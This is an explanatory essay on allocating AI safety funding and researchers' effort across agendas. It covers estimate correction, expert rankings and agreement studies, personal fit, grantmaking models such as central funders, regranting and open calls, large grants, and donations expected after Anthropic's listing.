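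The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about their choice but doesn't mean they chose badly. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option that looks best is still the best choice.

The ranking can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler recommend starting from a prior, meaning what one would expect of a typical option before studying it, and moving each estimate towards it. In a simple version with bell-curve errors, the corrected value is

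w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = 1 / (1 + (e/t)²).

Here e is the typical size of the errors in the estimate, and t is how widely the true values of such options vary.

Suppose a typical agenda is worth 4, and true values vary with a standard deviation of 2. A funder estimates that a well-studied agenda is worth 8, with a typical error of 1, and that a speculative one is worth 12, with a typical error of 4. The estimates get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with the remaining weight on the typical value of 4, so the corrected values are 7.2 and 5.6, which puts the well-studied agenda ahead.

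But with linear returns, the correction only changes which agenda should get all of the funder's money, from the speculative one to the well-studied one. It gives no reason to split the money between them.

Correcting the estimates can change how a funder splits money between the agendas if the funder already had reason to split it. With logarithmic returns, the well-studied agenda would get 40 percent of the money under the uncorrected estimates and 56 percent under the corrected ones. The correction also narrows the gap between the two agendas' estimates from 4 to 1.6, so further research on either agenda is more likely to change the funder's mind.

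Nobody has observed the true value of enough AI safety agendas to know how widely those values vary or how large the errors in estimating them usually are. The errors may also be shared. If a funder overestimates every interpretability project for the same reason, comparing the projects won't reveal the mistake. A funder can at least examine the evidence for its favourite agenda more sceptically than the evidence for the others, and give less weight to high estimates that depend on long chains of guesses.

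### Probabilities given as ranges

A funder who can't settle on a single probability may still be willing to state a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. One common rule permits any allocation unless another has a higher expected value under every probability in the range.

In the example at the start of this section, all the money should go to A if the probability that future AI systems resemble today's is above 25 percent. If the funder's range for that probability is 30 to 70 percent, A is better throughout, so funding only A is the only permissible choice. If the range is 10 to 50 percent, A is better at some probabilities and B at others, so it is permissible to put all the money on A, all on B, or any split between them.

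Some people narrow this down with a further rule. In one that Greaves and colleagues describe, the funder considers the highest and lowest expected values an allocation has within the range, and gives the lowest a weight that reflects how pessimistic the funder is. With a range of 10 to 50 percent, a funder who gives the lowest value a weight of 0.6 should put everything on A, while one who gives it a weight of 0.65 should give A only 25 percent, the same as under maximin. This small difference in pessimism, which no evidence about AI could settle, moves three quarters of the money.

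If a funder knows equally little about every option, an even split can come close to maximising the worst-case expected value, according to *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*. But each research area's share then depends on how the funder divides the field into agendas. Interpretability gets 10 percent of the money if it is one of ten agendas, but 31 percent if the funder splits it into four, making 13 in total. Spreading the field's roughly 600 technical researchers evenly over 40 agendas would put 15 on each, which would achieve nothing if an agenda needed at least 20 to make progress.

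When a range of probabilities leaves many allocations permissible, the funder can split its money but does not have to. It can choose on other grounds, such as which teams are available or what it would learn. It should be wary of switching every year merely because each choice is permissible, since moving the whole budget from A to B and back could leave both agendas unfinished.

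## Individual researchers: comparative advantage or the top-ranked agenda

A funder can divide its money among several agendas, but most researchers can do serious work on only one at a time. Suppose experts rank agenda 1 first, but a researcher expects to do better work on agenda 2. The experts may be right about what a typical person would achieve on each agenda, but this researcher may not be typical.

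### Personal fit

Personal fit is how productive a given person would be in one line of work compared with another. Suppose a unit of work on agenda 1 is worth 1.5 times as much as a unit on agenda 2, and the researcher would produce 2 units a year on agenda 1 or 6 on agenda 2. If a unit on agenda 2 counts as 1, the researcher's year is worth

- on agenda 1: 1.5 × 2 = 3
- on agenda 2: 1 × 6 = 6

and the researcher should choose agenda 2, although most people would do more good on agenda 1.

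The lower-ranked agenda is the better choice here because the researcher is three times as productive on it, which outweighs the 1.5-fold difference in value. If agenda 1 were worth five times as much per unit as agenda 2, it would be the better choice, by 10 to 6. So people who stress fit and people who stress rankings disagree mainly about whether value or a person's productivity varies more between agendas, and nobody has measured either difference for AI safety.

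The 1.5 has to refer to the value of one more unit of work, because an agenda that should have most of the field's researchers may already have enough of them.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage matters when several people have to divide the work between them. It belongs to the person who gives up least elsewhere by taking a task, even when someone else is better at it. Suppose researchers X and Y would produce the following value in a year:

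| Researcher | On agenda 1 | On agenda 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 |
| Y | 9 | 3 |

X is better than Y at both agendas, and both people do their best work on agenda 1. But if each agenda needs someone, X should take agenda 2, because X loses only 2 by moving there, while Y would lose 6. The total is then 8 + 9 = 17, compared with 10 + 3 = 13 the other way round.

X could reach the same answer by asking who would do each job otherwise. X would produce only 1 more than Y on agenda 1, but 5 more on agenda 2.

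The argument from comparative advantage assumes that each agenda needs someone, and it gives no reason to staff one that doesn't. If both researchers could work on agenda 1 without getting in each other's way, they would produce 19 there, more than under either division. Without the requirement to staff both agendas, splitting up is better only if working on the same one would lower their combined output by more than about 11 percent.

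X also has to know roughly what Y can do and whether Y is available. A research director who manages both can find this out, but someone choosing a first job usually can't. They can at least ask the team on agenda 1 how good its next-best applicant is.

### The advice researchers get

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives personal fit a lot of weight because the most productive people in many fields achieve several times as much as the typical person. It also advises people with shared goals to think of their work as one portfolio and to consider their comparative advantage within the group. The portfolio advice is most useful in a field like AI safety, where many people share a goal and can discuss who should do what.

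Woodside and Hendrycks advised individual researchers, but not the field as a whole, to bet on the single approach with the highest expected value. In his reply, Neel Nanda said that he was far more productive at interpretability than at anything else he had tried, as an example of how much personal fit matters.

These two views are compatible if "highest expected value" means the expected value of the researcher's own work. They conflict only if the researcher takes the expected value from someone else's ranking without adjusting it for personal fit. How much to adjust it depends partly on how trustworthy the ranking is.

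### A survey that ranked 105 research areas

The most systematic ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security from a list of 105, with each person rating only those in their own field. They invited 515 people, mostly researchers whose publications they had used as examples of the areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

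Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25.

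| Area | Rank | Promise | People who rated its importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Applying interpretability methods and checking that they work | 13 | 17.50 | 8 |
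| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Analysing a network's features and circuits | 60 | 10.86 | 7 |

Practical testing and monitoring did well, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn came near the bottom. But the exact order means little. All three people who rated the top area's importance gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 19.1, level with fifth place.

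Different people also rated different areas, so a few generous raters could lift their own field above another. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that there are many good opportunities, but we would also expect it if people think well of the areas they know. Because the survey was anonymous, the team couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

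Experts in the same area sometimes disagreed sharply. Seven people rated the importance of work on features and circuits, and their scores varied about as much as 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 do. A student who asked one of them for advice might have heard that the work was vital or that it was nearly useless. Experts agreed much more about finding abilities that models hide during testing. Sixteen people rated this area, more than any other, and it ranked sixth.

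The areas ranked 13th and 60th both fall under "interpretability", so anyone following the ranking has to look at particular projects. The survey question was also about $10 million over two years, which suits a funder planning a short programme, but a researcher may spend ten years on an agenda. Access control (limits on who can use a model and how) scored 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability, but it could be a good choice for a security engineer willing to stay with it.

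If promise scores measured value per unit of work, the top area would be worth only 1.25 times as much as the 15th, and anyone over 25 percent more productive in the 15th should choose it. The scores don't measure value that precisely, and the real gap could be much larger, or the 15th area could be the more valuable one. But someone who is twice as productive in a slightly lower-ranked area would need better evidence than this survey to justify leaving it.

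### How often experienced researchers agree

The survey shows how experts score areas, but not how accurate those scores are, because nobody knows the right answers. The next best test is whether experts agree when they judge the same work. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this while building *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026 that measures how well AI models judge safety research proposals.

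Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions, 135 in total. Four researchers scored each set of three independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49 percent, and it was clearly above chance only for judgments where a researcher reported strong confidence, at 68 percent. When the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement was 83 percent, though that rests on only 19 comparisons.

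Baig and colleagues also studied recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, someone had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they judged importance, tractability and novelty differently or disagreed about how to weigh them. More careful reading would fix the first kind of disagreement, but not the other two.

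For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which one researcher had a confident and clear preference after discussion. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48 percent at low effort. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

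A researcher who asked one of these models which of two safety projects to choose would therefore get a poor prediction of what experienced people would say. The model's answer could still be right, because the benchmark measures agreement with humans, and a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

A commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that the comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models couldn't. Baig and colleagues accepted that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgments. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. People choosing an agenda for several years would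 presumably think for longer and might agree more often.

### Weighing a ranking against fit

Agreement between experts gives a rough idea of how much a researcher should defer to them. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two experts are each right with probability a and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

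An agreement rate of 53 percent then means that each expert is right about 62 percent of the time.

Suppose one of two agendas is worth three times as much per unit of work as the other, and the researcher has only one expert's opinion about which it is. If a, the probability that the expert is right, is 0.62, a unit of work on the expert's favourite is worth 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.24 on average, and a unit on the other is worth 1.76. The researcher should choose the other agenda if they would be more than about 1.3 times as productive there.

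| How often two experts agree | How often each is right | How many times as productive the researcher must be on the lower-ranked agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 1.3 |
| 68% | 80% | 1.9 |
| 77% | 87% | 2.2 |
| Always | 100% | 3 |

This calculation also shows why a newcomer should usually ask several people. If five experts are each right 62 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them is right about 72 percent of the time. The newcomer would then need to be about 1.6 times as productive on the lower-ranked agenda, instead of 1.3 times. Someone new to the field probably judges agendas less accurately than any of the five, so it makes sense for them to defer to the experts on what the agendas are worth and use their own evidence mainly to judge what they are good at.

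Experts' mistakes are probably correlated, though. If all five learned the field from the same people, they could agree because they share a false assumption, so asking the fifth would add little and the table would overstate how often they are right. The proposals in *TASTE* also resembled four-month projects for one or two people, and experts may be better or worse at comparing whole agendas. The numbers are only a guide to the trade-off between an agenda's ranking and a researcher's fit.

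### Joining a strong team first

A newcomer can also postpone the choice by joining the team that would teach them most, even if its agenda is neither top-ranked nor the best fit for them. Suppose someone would produce 3 units of value a year if they started by working alone on their preferred agenda. If they first spent two years with a strong team on another agenda, they would produce 2 units a year there, and then 6 a year on their preferred agenda because of what they had learned.

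Over six years, roughly the time until the summit survey's median date for AGI, they would produce 28 by joining the team first and 18 by working alone throughout. Joining the team is better if they have more than about two years and eight months. If the team taught them only enough to reach 4.5 a year, joining would be better only if they had more than three years and four months.

A team large enough to do good work also has people who can tell a newcomer when an idea is bad. The main danger is that the newcomer never leaves. After two years, their friends, publications and job offers are all tied to the team's agenda, and the training has become a career. Staying may be fine, since their fit with the agenda has changed too, but newcomers would still benefit from deciding in advance what they want to learn and when they will reconsider.

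### Judging fit early

Early evidence about fit is weak. Someone who gets a good result after three months on an agenda may be talented, or may have had an easy problem or an unusually helpful mentor. Smith and Winkler's correction for optimistic estimates applies here too. Suppose people like this researcher typically produce 4 units a year on an agenda, their true output varies between agendas with a standard deviation of 1, and a three-month trial measures it with a standard error of 2. The trial result then gets a weight of only 0.2. If that result is 9 units a year on agenda 2, the best estimate is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

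If the researcher would produce the typical 4 on agenda 1, and work there is worth 1.5 times as much as work on agenda 2, then agenda 1 is the better choice, at 6 to 5. Taking the trial at face value would have favoured agenda 2, at 9 to 6.

Fellowships have reason to measure fit before they admit people. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants for summer 2026 evaluated a hypothetical research direction. About 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who reached that stage for empirical work took it. MATS wanted to know whether the scores predict which applicants get ranked. Even a test that predicted this perfectly would only show which applicants the selectors prefer before the work begins. To measure fit, MATS would have to compare the scores with what fellows achieve some years later, ideally on more than one agenda.

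A researcher's fit with an agenda also changes over time. In the first example, the researcher produced 2 units a year on agenda 1 and 6 on agenda 2. Suppose their output on agenda 2 would stay at 6, but on agenda 1 it would grow by 1 unit every year. Since work on agenda 1 is worth 1.5 times as much, its yearly value would be 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5 and 9. After five years each agenda would have yielded a total of 30, and from then on agenda 1 would be ahead. A researcher with ten years left should probably choose the agenda where they can improve, and one with three years left the agenda they are already better at.

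AI may change a researcher's fit for a type of work faster than practice does. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI models and human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The problems were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show that AI can choose what to work on. But a researcher whose main strength is running efficient experiments on a well-defined problem shouldn't assume that this will still set them apart in two years.

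Enjoyment is another unreliable sign. People often enjoy what they are good at, and someone who enjoys the work will probably work harder and persist longer. But an agenda can also be fun because its puzzles are neat, or because nobody can tell whether the answers are useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly expected too many researchers to choose undirected work because they enjoy it. Researchers who suspect this of themselves could check whether other people use their results, or ask a mentor who has supervised several people on the same agenda how they compare with the others.

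### Agendas that suit nobody yet

If all researchers work where they are most productive, some agendas may stay empty. People become good at the work that existing teams teach, and a new agenda has no team to teach it. Expert rankings may also omit it. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of their 105 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. One of these was technical methods for reducing concentration of power, a threat on which most respondents to the summit survey wanted more effort. An area's absence from a ranking is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

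Suppose ten researchers would each produce 10 units of work a year on a popular agenda. On an empty one, nine of them would produce 3 and the tenth would produce 5. If they consider only their own productivity, all ten will choose the popular agenda. But suppose work by the first person to join the empty agenda is worth three times as much per unit, because nobody else is doing it. The tenth researcher's year would then be worth 15 there and 10 on the popular agenda, so that person should move. A year from any of the other nine would be worth only 9 there, so they should stay.

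The tenth researcher may be hard to find, because they could be a lawyer or security engineer who has never considered AI safety, or a safety researcher who doesn't realise their colleagues would find the move even harder. Someone only moderately suited to a neglected agenda should ask whether anyone better is likely to take it. If nobody is, and the agenda is valuable enough, being the best person available can matter more than being better at other work.

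## How funding institutions concentrate or spread the money

Even a researcher with the right agenda needs funding. A foundation with one team of specialists will probably fund different projects than ten donors who each follow their own judgement, even if they all want to prevent the same catastrophe.

### Four ways to choose grants

Coefficient Giving is a central grantmaker. Most of its money for AI safety comes from one partner, Good Ventures, and its own staff decide where it goes. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they assess incoming proposals, renew grants to organisations that have done well, and recruit founders to fill gaps in the field. One staff member investigates a grant, and usually only one other person now has to approve it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the Fields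 Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

Staff who can see a whole portfolio can notice when nobody is working on a research agenda, or give one team a very large sum. But if the relevant specialist dislikes a project, there may be few other funders for it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on several temporary evaluators, known as recommenders. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, helped develop software for the fund's grant rounds and now offers a streamlined version to other donors as Lightcone Commons. A round on the new platform has four steps:

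1. Applicants send in a short case for funding. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that haven't applied.
2. The evaluators assess the projects and argue about them, and donors can read the records.
3. Each donor decides how much money, if any, should follow each evaluator's recommendations. The platform shows where it would go, and donors who don't like the result can leave.
4. Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. Two who are giving $6 million and $2 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project.

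The last step makes donors less tempted to wait. A donor would rather pay last, because if others fund a popular project first, that donor has more money left for projects nobody else would fund.

Using several evaluators can spread the money. For example, suppose three evaluators score three agendas by the value produced per million dollars, and returns are linear.

| Agenda | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator | Average |
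|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6.7 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 12 | 5 |

A foundation with $9 million that relies on the evaluators' average scores puts everything into agenda A and expects 60 units of value. If each evaluator controls $3 million instead, their disagreement leads each to fund a different agenda, and the expected total by the same averages falls to 53 units. Suppose, however, that each evaluator is an expert on their favourite agenda and has scored it correctly. The agendas are then worth 9, 9 and 12 units per $1 million, so the three separate budgets produce 90 units, while the foundation gets 81. Separate budgets are therefore most useful when evaluators know different things.

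Regranting goes further by letting individuals make grants without persuading a committee. Manifund, which published the funding table cited earlier, gives each selected regrantor a budget. The regrantor picks a project and explains the choice in public, and Manifund checks that the grant is legal and charitable before paying it. This makes small grants practical. If one foundation employee can investigate 25 grants a year, 200 small grants would take eight years, but 50 regrantors could make them in a year by choosing four each.

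The disadvantage is that one person's mistake is enough to fund a harmful project, as with golden tickets. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used regranting widely in 2022 before the exchange collapsed. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspects that a similarly freewheeling period has begun and asks which of the earlier grants did the most harm. In reply, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen repeated an earlier proposal for an "AI safety court" that would rule on allegations for the whole community.

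In an open call, a funder describes the work it wants and waits for applications. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The first form took less than an hour, and applicants could expect a decision within eight weeks.

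A call for proposals can spread money only as widely as its topics and applicants allow. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed 21 areas of technical safety research, starred the foundation's favourites and said the bar would be high for some others. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker there, wrote that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Inviting proposals for an agenda may achieve little if nobody is ready to work on it.

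### How the field is divided now

The 2025 review by Arb Research gives rough estimates of how many people work on each technical agenda, with more than 500 on iterative alignment but only 10 to 50 on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge or abilities from a model. Most of the industry funds iterative alignment. Unlearning's backers include Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, government institutes and AI companies.

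These estimates can't be turned into shares of the field, because the two sources evidently define safety research differently. If 500 of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the public headcount worked on iterative alignment, only 100 would be left for dozens of other agendas. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry, used public information, and left out policy, misuse and most work on restraining AI capabilities. Its reviewers say they mostly capture problems that someone can write a paper about, so they may miss new agendas that are still hard to explain.

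Philanthropists have little control over the largest group, the people who work on iterative alignment, because AI companies employ most of them and would probably do so whatever outside donors did. A foundation that wants to balance the field should therefore consider what companies already pay for as well as its own grants.

The outside money is more concentrated than the people. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of it in 2025, by either its own figure of $351 million or Manifund's of $409 million. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which is at least 54 percent of the $1.85 billion in Manifund's November table. Its share seems to be falling because other donors' giving is growing even faster. In August 2026, it committed $352 million, slightly more than its own figure for all of 2025.

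Manifund's table divides the money by funder, so it shows how many people are making independent decisions but not how varied the research is. One foundation could be supporting many different agendas, for example, and dozens of small donors could all be supporting the same one.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than the foundation's technical safety team gave in total in 2025.

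Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The money is for mathematical theory and careful experiments that could increase confidence that an AI system is aligned. Resolution would also consider it useful to learn why alignment is hard. It plans to pay well above academic and nonprofit salaries, but not to match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It will buy computing for AI systems that help with theory and for small and medium-sized experiments, but won't train large models.

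Resolution gives two reasons for doing this now. The first is that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, where researchers have more ways to check an answer than they do when trying to raise a test score. The second is that donors can now fund work on a scale closer to that of the AI companies. Both reasons rest on an argument about critical mass. Resolution thinks good research will continue in universities and small nonprofits, but it wants to bring together enough excellent researchers to work as fast as the companies do.

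Coefficient Giving says it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which leaves less time to start with a small grant and expand it later.

A simple example shows what that time is worth. Suppose a new laboratory has a 25 percent chance of being good. At full size, a good laboratory produces 10 units of value a year and a bad one produces nothing, and five years remain. The funder can choose between two plans:

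- Pay $160 million immediately. The laboratory produces 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 units on average.
- Pay $20 million for a small team, find out within a year whether it is good, and pay the other $140 million only if it is. This costs $55 million on average and produces 0.25 × 40 = 10 units, ignoring anything the small team achieves.

Starting big costs another $105 million on average and adds 2.5 units, so each extra unit costs $42 million. Under the second plan, a unit costs $5.5 million. A funder with plenty of other good projects should start small. A funder has a better reason to start big if it can't find other good uses for the $105 million, or if it thinks a small team would be too small to reveal anything.

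The conditions on the $52 million give only limited protection against funding an approach that doesn't work. Resolution gets less if it can't hire or doesn't need the computing, but the announced conditions don't mention research results.

Resolution plans to spread its work across several connected research areas, and its base grant includes a small budget for funding outside research and shared infrastructure. But the areas will have the same leaders and will largely depend on the same assumption, that AI can speed up work on alignment theory. If that assumption is wrong, all of them could fall short. Resolution also starts with a single funder, though it hopes to attract others after some early success.

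### Project Tailwind and the limits of staff time

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also launched *Project Tailwind*, a much broader call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. The foundation sees talent as the main bottleneck and believes new institutions need founders. To find founders, it is using talent scouts, paying for successful referrals and holding pitch days.

Founders can propose ideas that aren't on the foundation's list. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

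| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Build a very large organisation or programme |

Promising candidates submit a proposal to Tailwind and then give staff a short pitch. Especially strong candidates can skip the proposal. A team whose idea is going well after three months can apply for the next level of funding before its first grant runs out. Tailwind can therefore spread money over many ideas at first and concentrate it later, although Resolution received a top-level grant at the start.

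The foundation advises applicants to talk to people already working on their idea. It also suggests that they consider starting a team inside an existing organisation, rather than founding a new one, if they would benefit from the existing organisation's size, expertise or reputation.

The money in the Resolution grant could fund between 80 and 800 pre-seed grants. Investigating that many would take one grantmaker between three and 32 years, at 25 a year. The Resolution grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. A foundation with too few staff therefore has a reason to make large grants regardless of which agendas are best. A grantmaker who investigates 25 grants a year needs an average grant of $1.2 million to move $30 million. The average has to be $4 million to move $100 million, which *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes as plausible for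 a new hire's first year.

Grants have become larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These organisations have track records, so the larger grants may simply reflect better evidence about them. But the foundation also closed an open call so that its staff could spend more time creating new organisations. A lack of staff can limit who gets to apply.

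### What the Anthropic listing changes

Much more money may soon arrive. Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations, all in shares. At the offer price, they were worth roughly the following.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
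| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5 percent of the company | $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching donations | $66 billion | Most holders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | Up to a year, with a part available after about 180 days |

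The figure for employees is based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even after employees can give their shares away, the money may stay in donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors recommend grants whenever they like.

None of these sources is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic has separately committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare also hope to attract the new donors.

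Even 5 percent of the first two sources, spread over ten years, would give AI safety about $680 million a year, or about 37 percent of all the outside giving expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving is already preparing for such an increase. It argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to plan, hire and expand. By this reasoning, funders should help organisations grow before anyone knows how much the new donors will give.

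### Donors who could lose their money together

Donors' losses can be correlated, just as the failures of research agendas can. Ten Anthropic employees with Anthropic shares may all have to cut their giving in the same week, so they diversify funding less than ten donors with unrelated wealth would. If each of five donors had an independent 10 percent chance of losing most of their money, the chance of all five losing it would be one in 100,000. If all five depended entirely on the same shares, it would be 10 percent.

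Austin Chen asks about an 80 percent fall in the value of the leading AI companies in the first item of a list written for an October 2026 strategy summit and published that November with comments from about five people. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen suspects that donors including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to such a fall, so having several donors may offer less protection than it seems to.

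One of Chen's commenters wondered whether this matters, since funding might be worth much less in a world where AI had crashed. That depends on how much less. With logarithmic returns, cutting the field's budget by 80 percent makes an additional dollar five times as valuable. If the crash also meant that dangerous systems were so much further away that safety work was a fifth as valuable, the two effects would cancel and donors would have no reason to sell their AI shares in advance. If the work were instead half as valuable, a dollar would still be worth 2.5 times as much after the crash, and donors should keep some of their money outside AI.

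Share prices can also fall without AI progress slowing. Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Safety organisations could then lose much of their income while the rival went on building the same kind of system.

The source of the money could also affect what recipients are willing to say. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. An evaluator that finds a serious fault in a leading model might lower the value of its own donors' shares. Multi-year grants paid in advance would help with both this problem and a crash in valuations, because donors couldn't withdraw the money after bad news.

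### Missing good projects or funding bad ones

A funder makes an error of omission when it turns down or never finds a project that would have been valuable, and an error of commission when it funds one that wastes resources or does harm. A bad grant displaces a good one when money is scarce, but may displace nothing when money is plentiful. Missing a good project is as much of a loss in either case. By this argument, richer funders should worry mainly about omission and accept more doubtful proposals.

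Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of being worth 10 units and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 2 units. A funder should reject it if the money could produce 3 units elsewhere, but fund it if so much money arrives that the next best use would produce only 0.5 units.

But suppose the project would also occupy a senior researcher who could produce 4 units on another team. Funding it would then mean giving up 4.5 units in total, so the funder should still refuse. Buck Shlegeris similarly criticized interpretability because the people who worked on it could have done something else. Extra money makes it easier to pay experienced researchers, but it can't quickly produce more of them or more of the mentors that newcomers need.

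A funder's wealth doesn't reduce the harm a project might do, either. If the project also had a 5 percent chance of doing 40 units of damage, its expected value would fall from 2 to zero. The worst result of a safety grant may be more than wasted money. One commenter on the foundation's recruitment post, for example, thought its early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

People who can judge such risks are scarce. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, which works out to roughly $31 million to $62 million each at this year's expected level of giving. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, for this reason, much of the new money might take years to spend. Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so neither source independently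 confirms the foundation's own complaint about this shortage. The arithmetic is still hard to dismiss unless grants can become much larger or much quicker to assess.

When money is plentiful, missing a good project is a bigger worry than funding a bad one, but mainly for projects that need little scarce talent and can't do much damage. For example, a funder could approve a computing budget for an established team with little checking, but should look much harder at a plan to hire 30 senior researchers away from other safety work.

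Funders could also save evaluators' time by sharing the reasons for their decisions. When Coefficient Giving leaves a good organisation short of money, outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient's staff decided against giving more or haven't had time to assess it. A commenter on the recruitment post suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund its reasons, so that the fund's temporary recommenders could spend their month or two on organisations that nobody has assessed.
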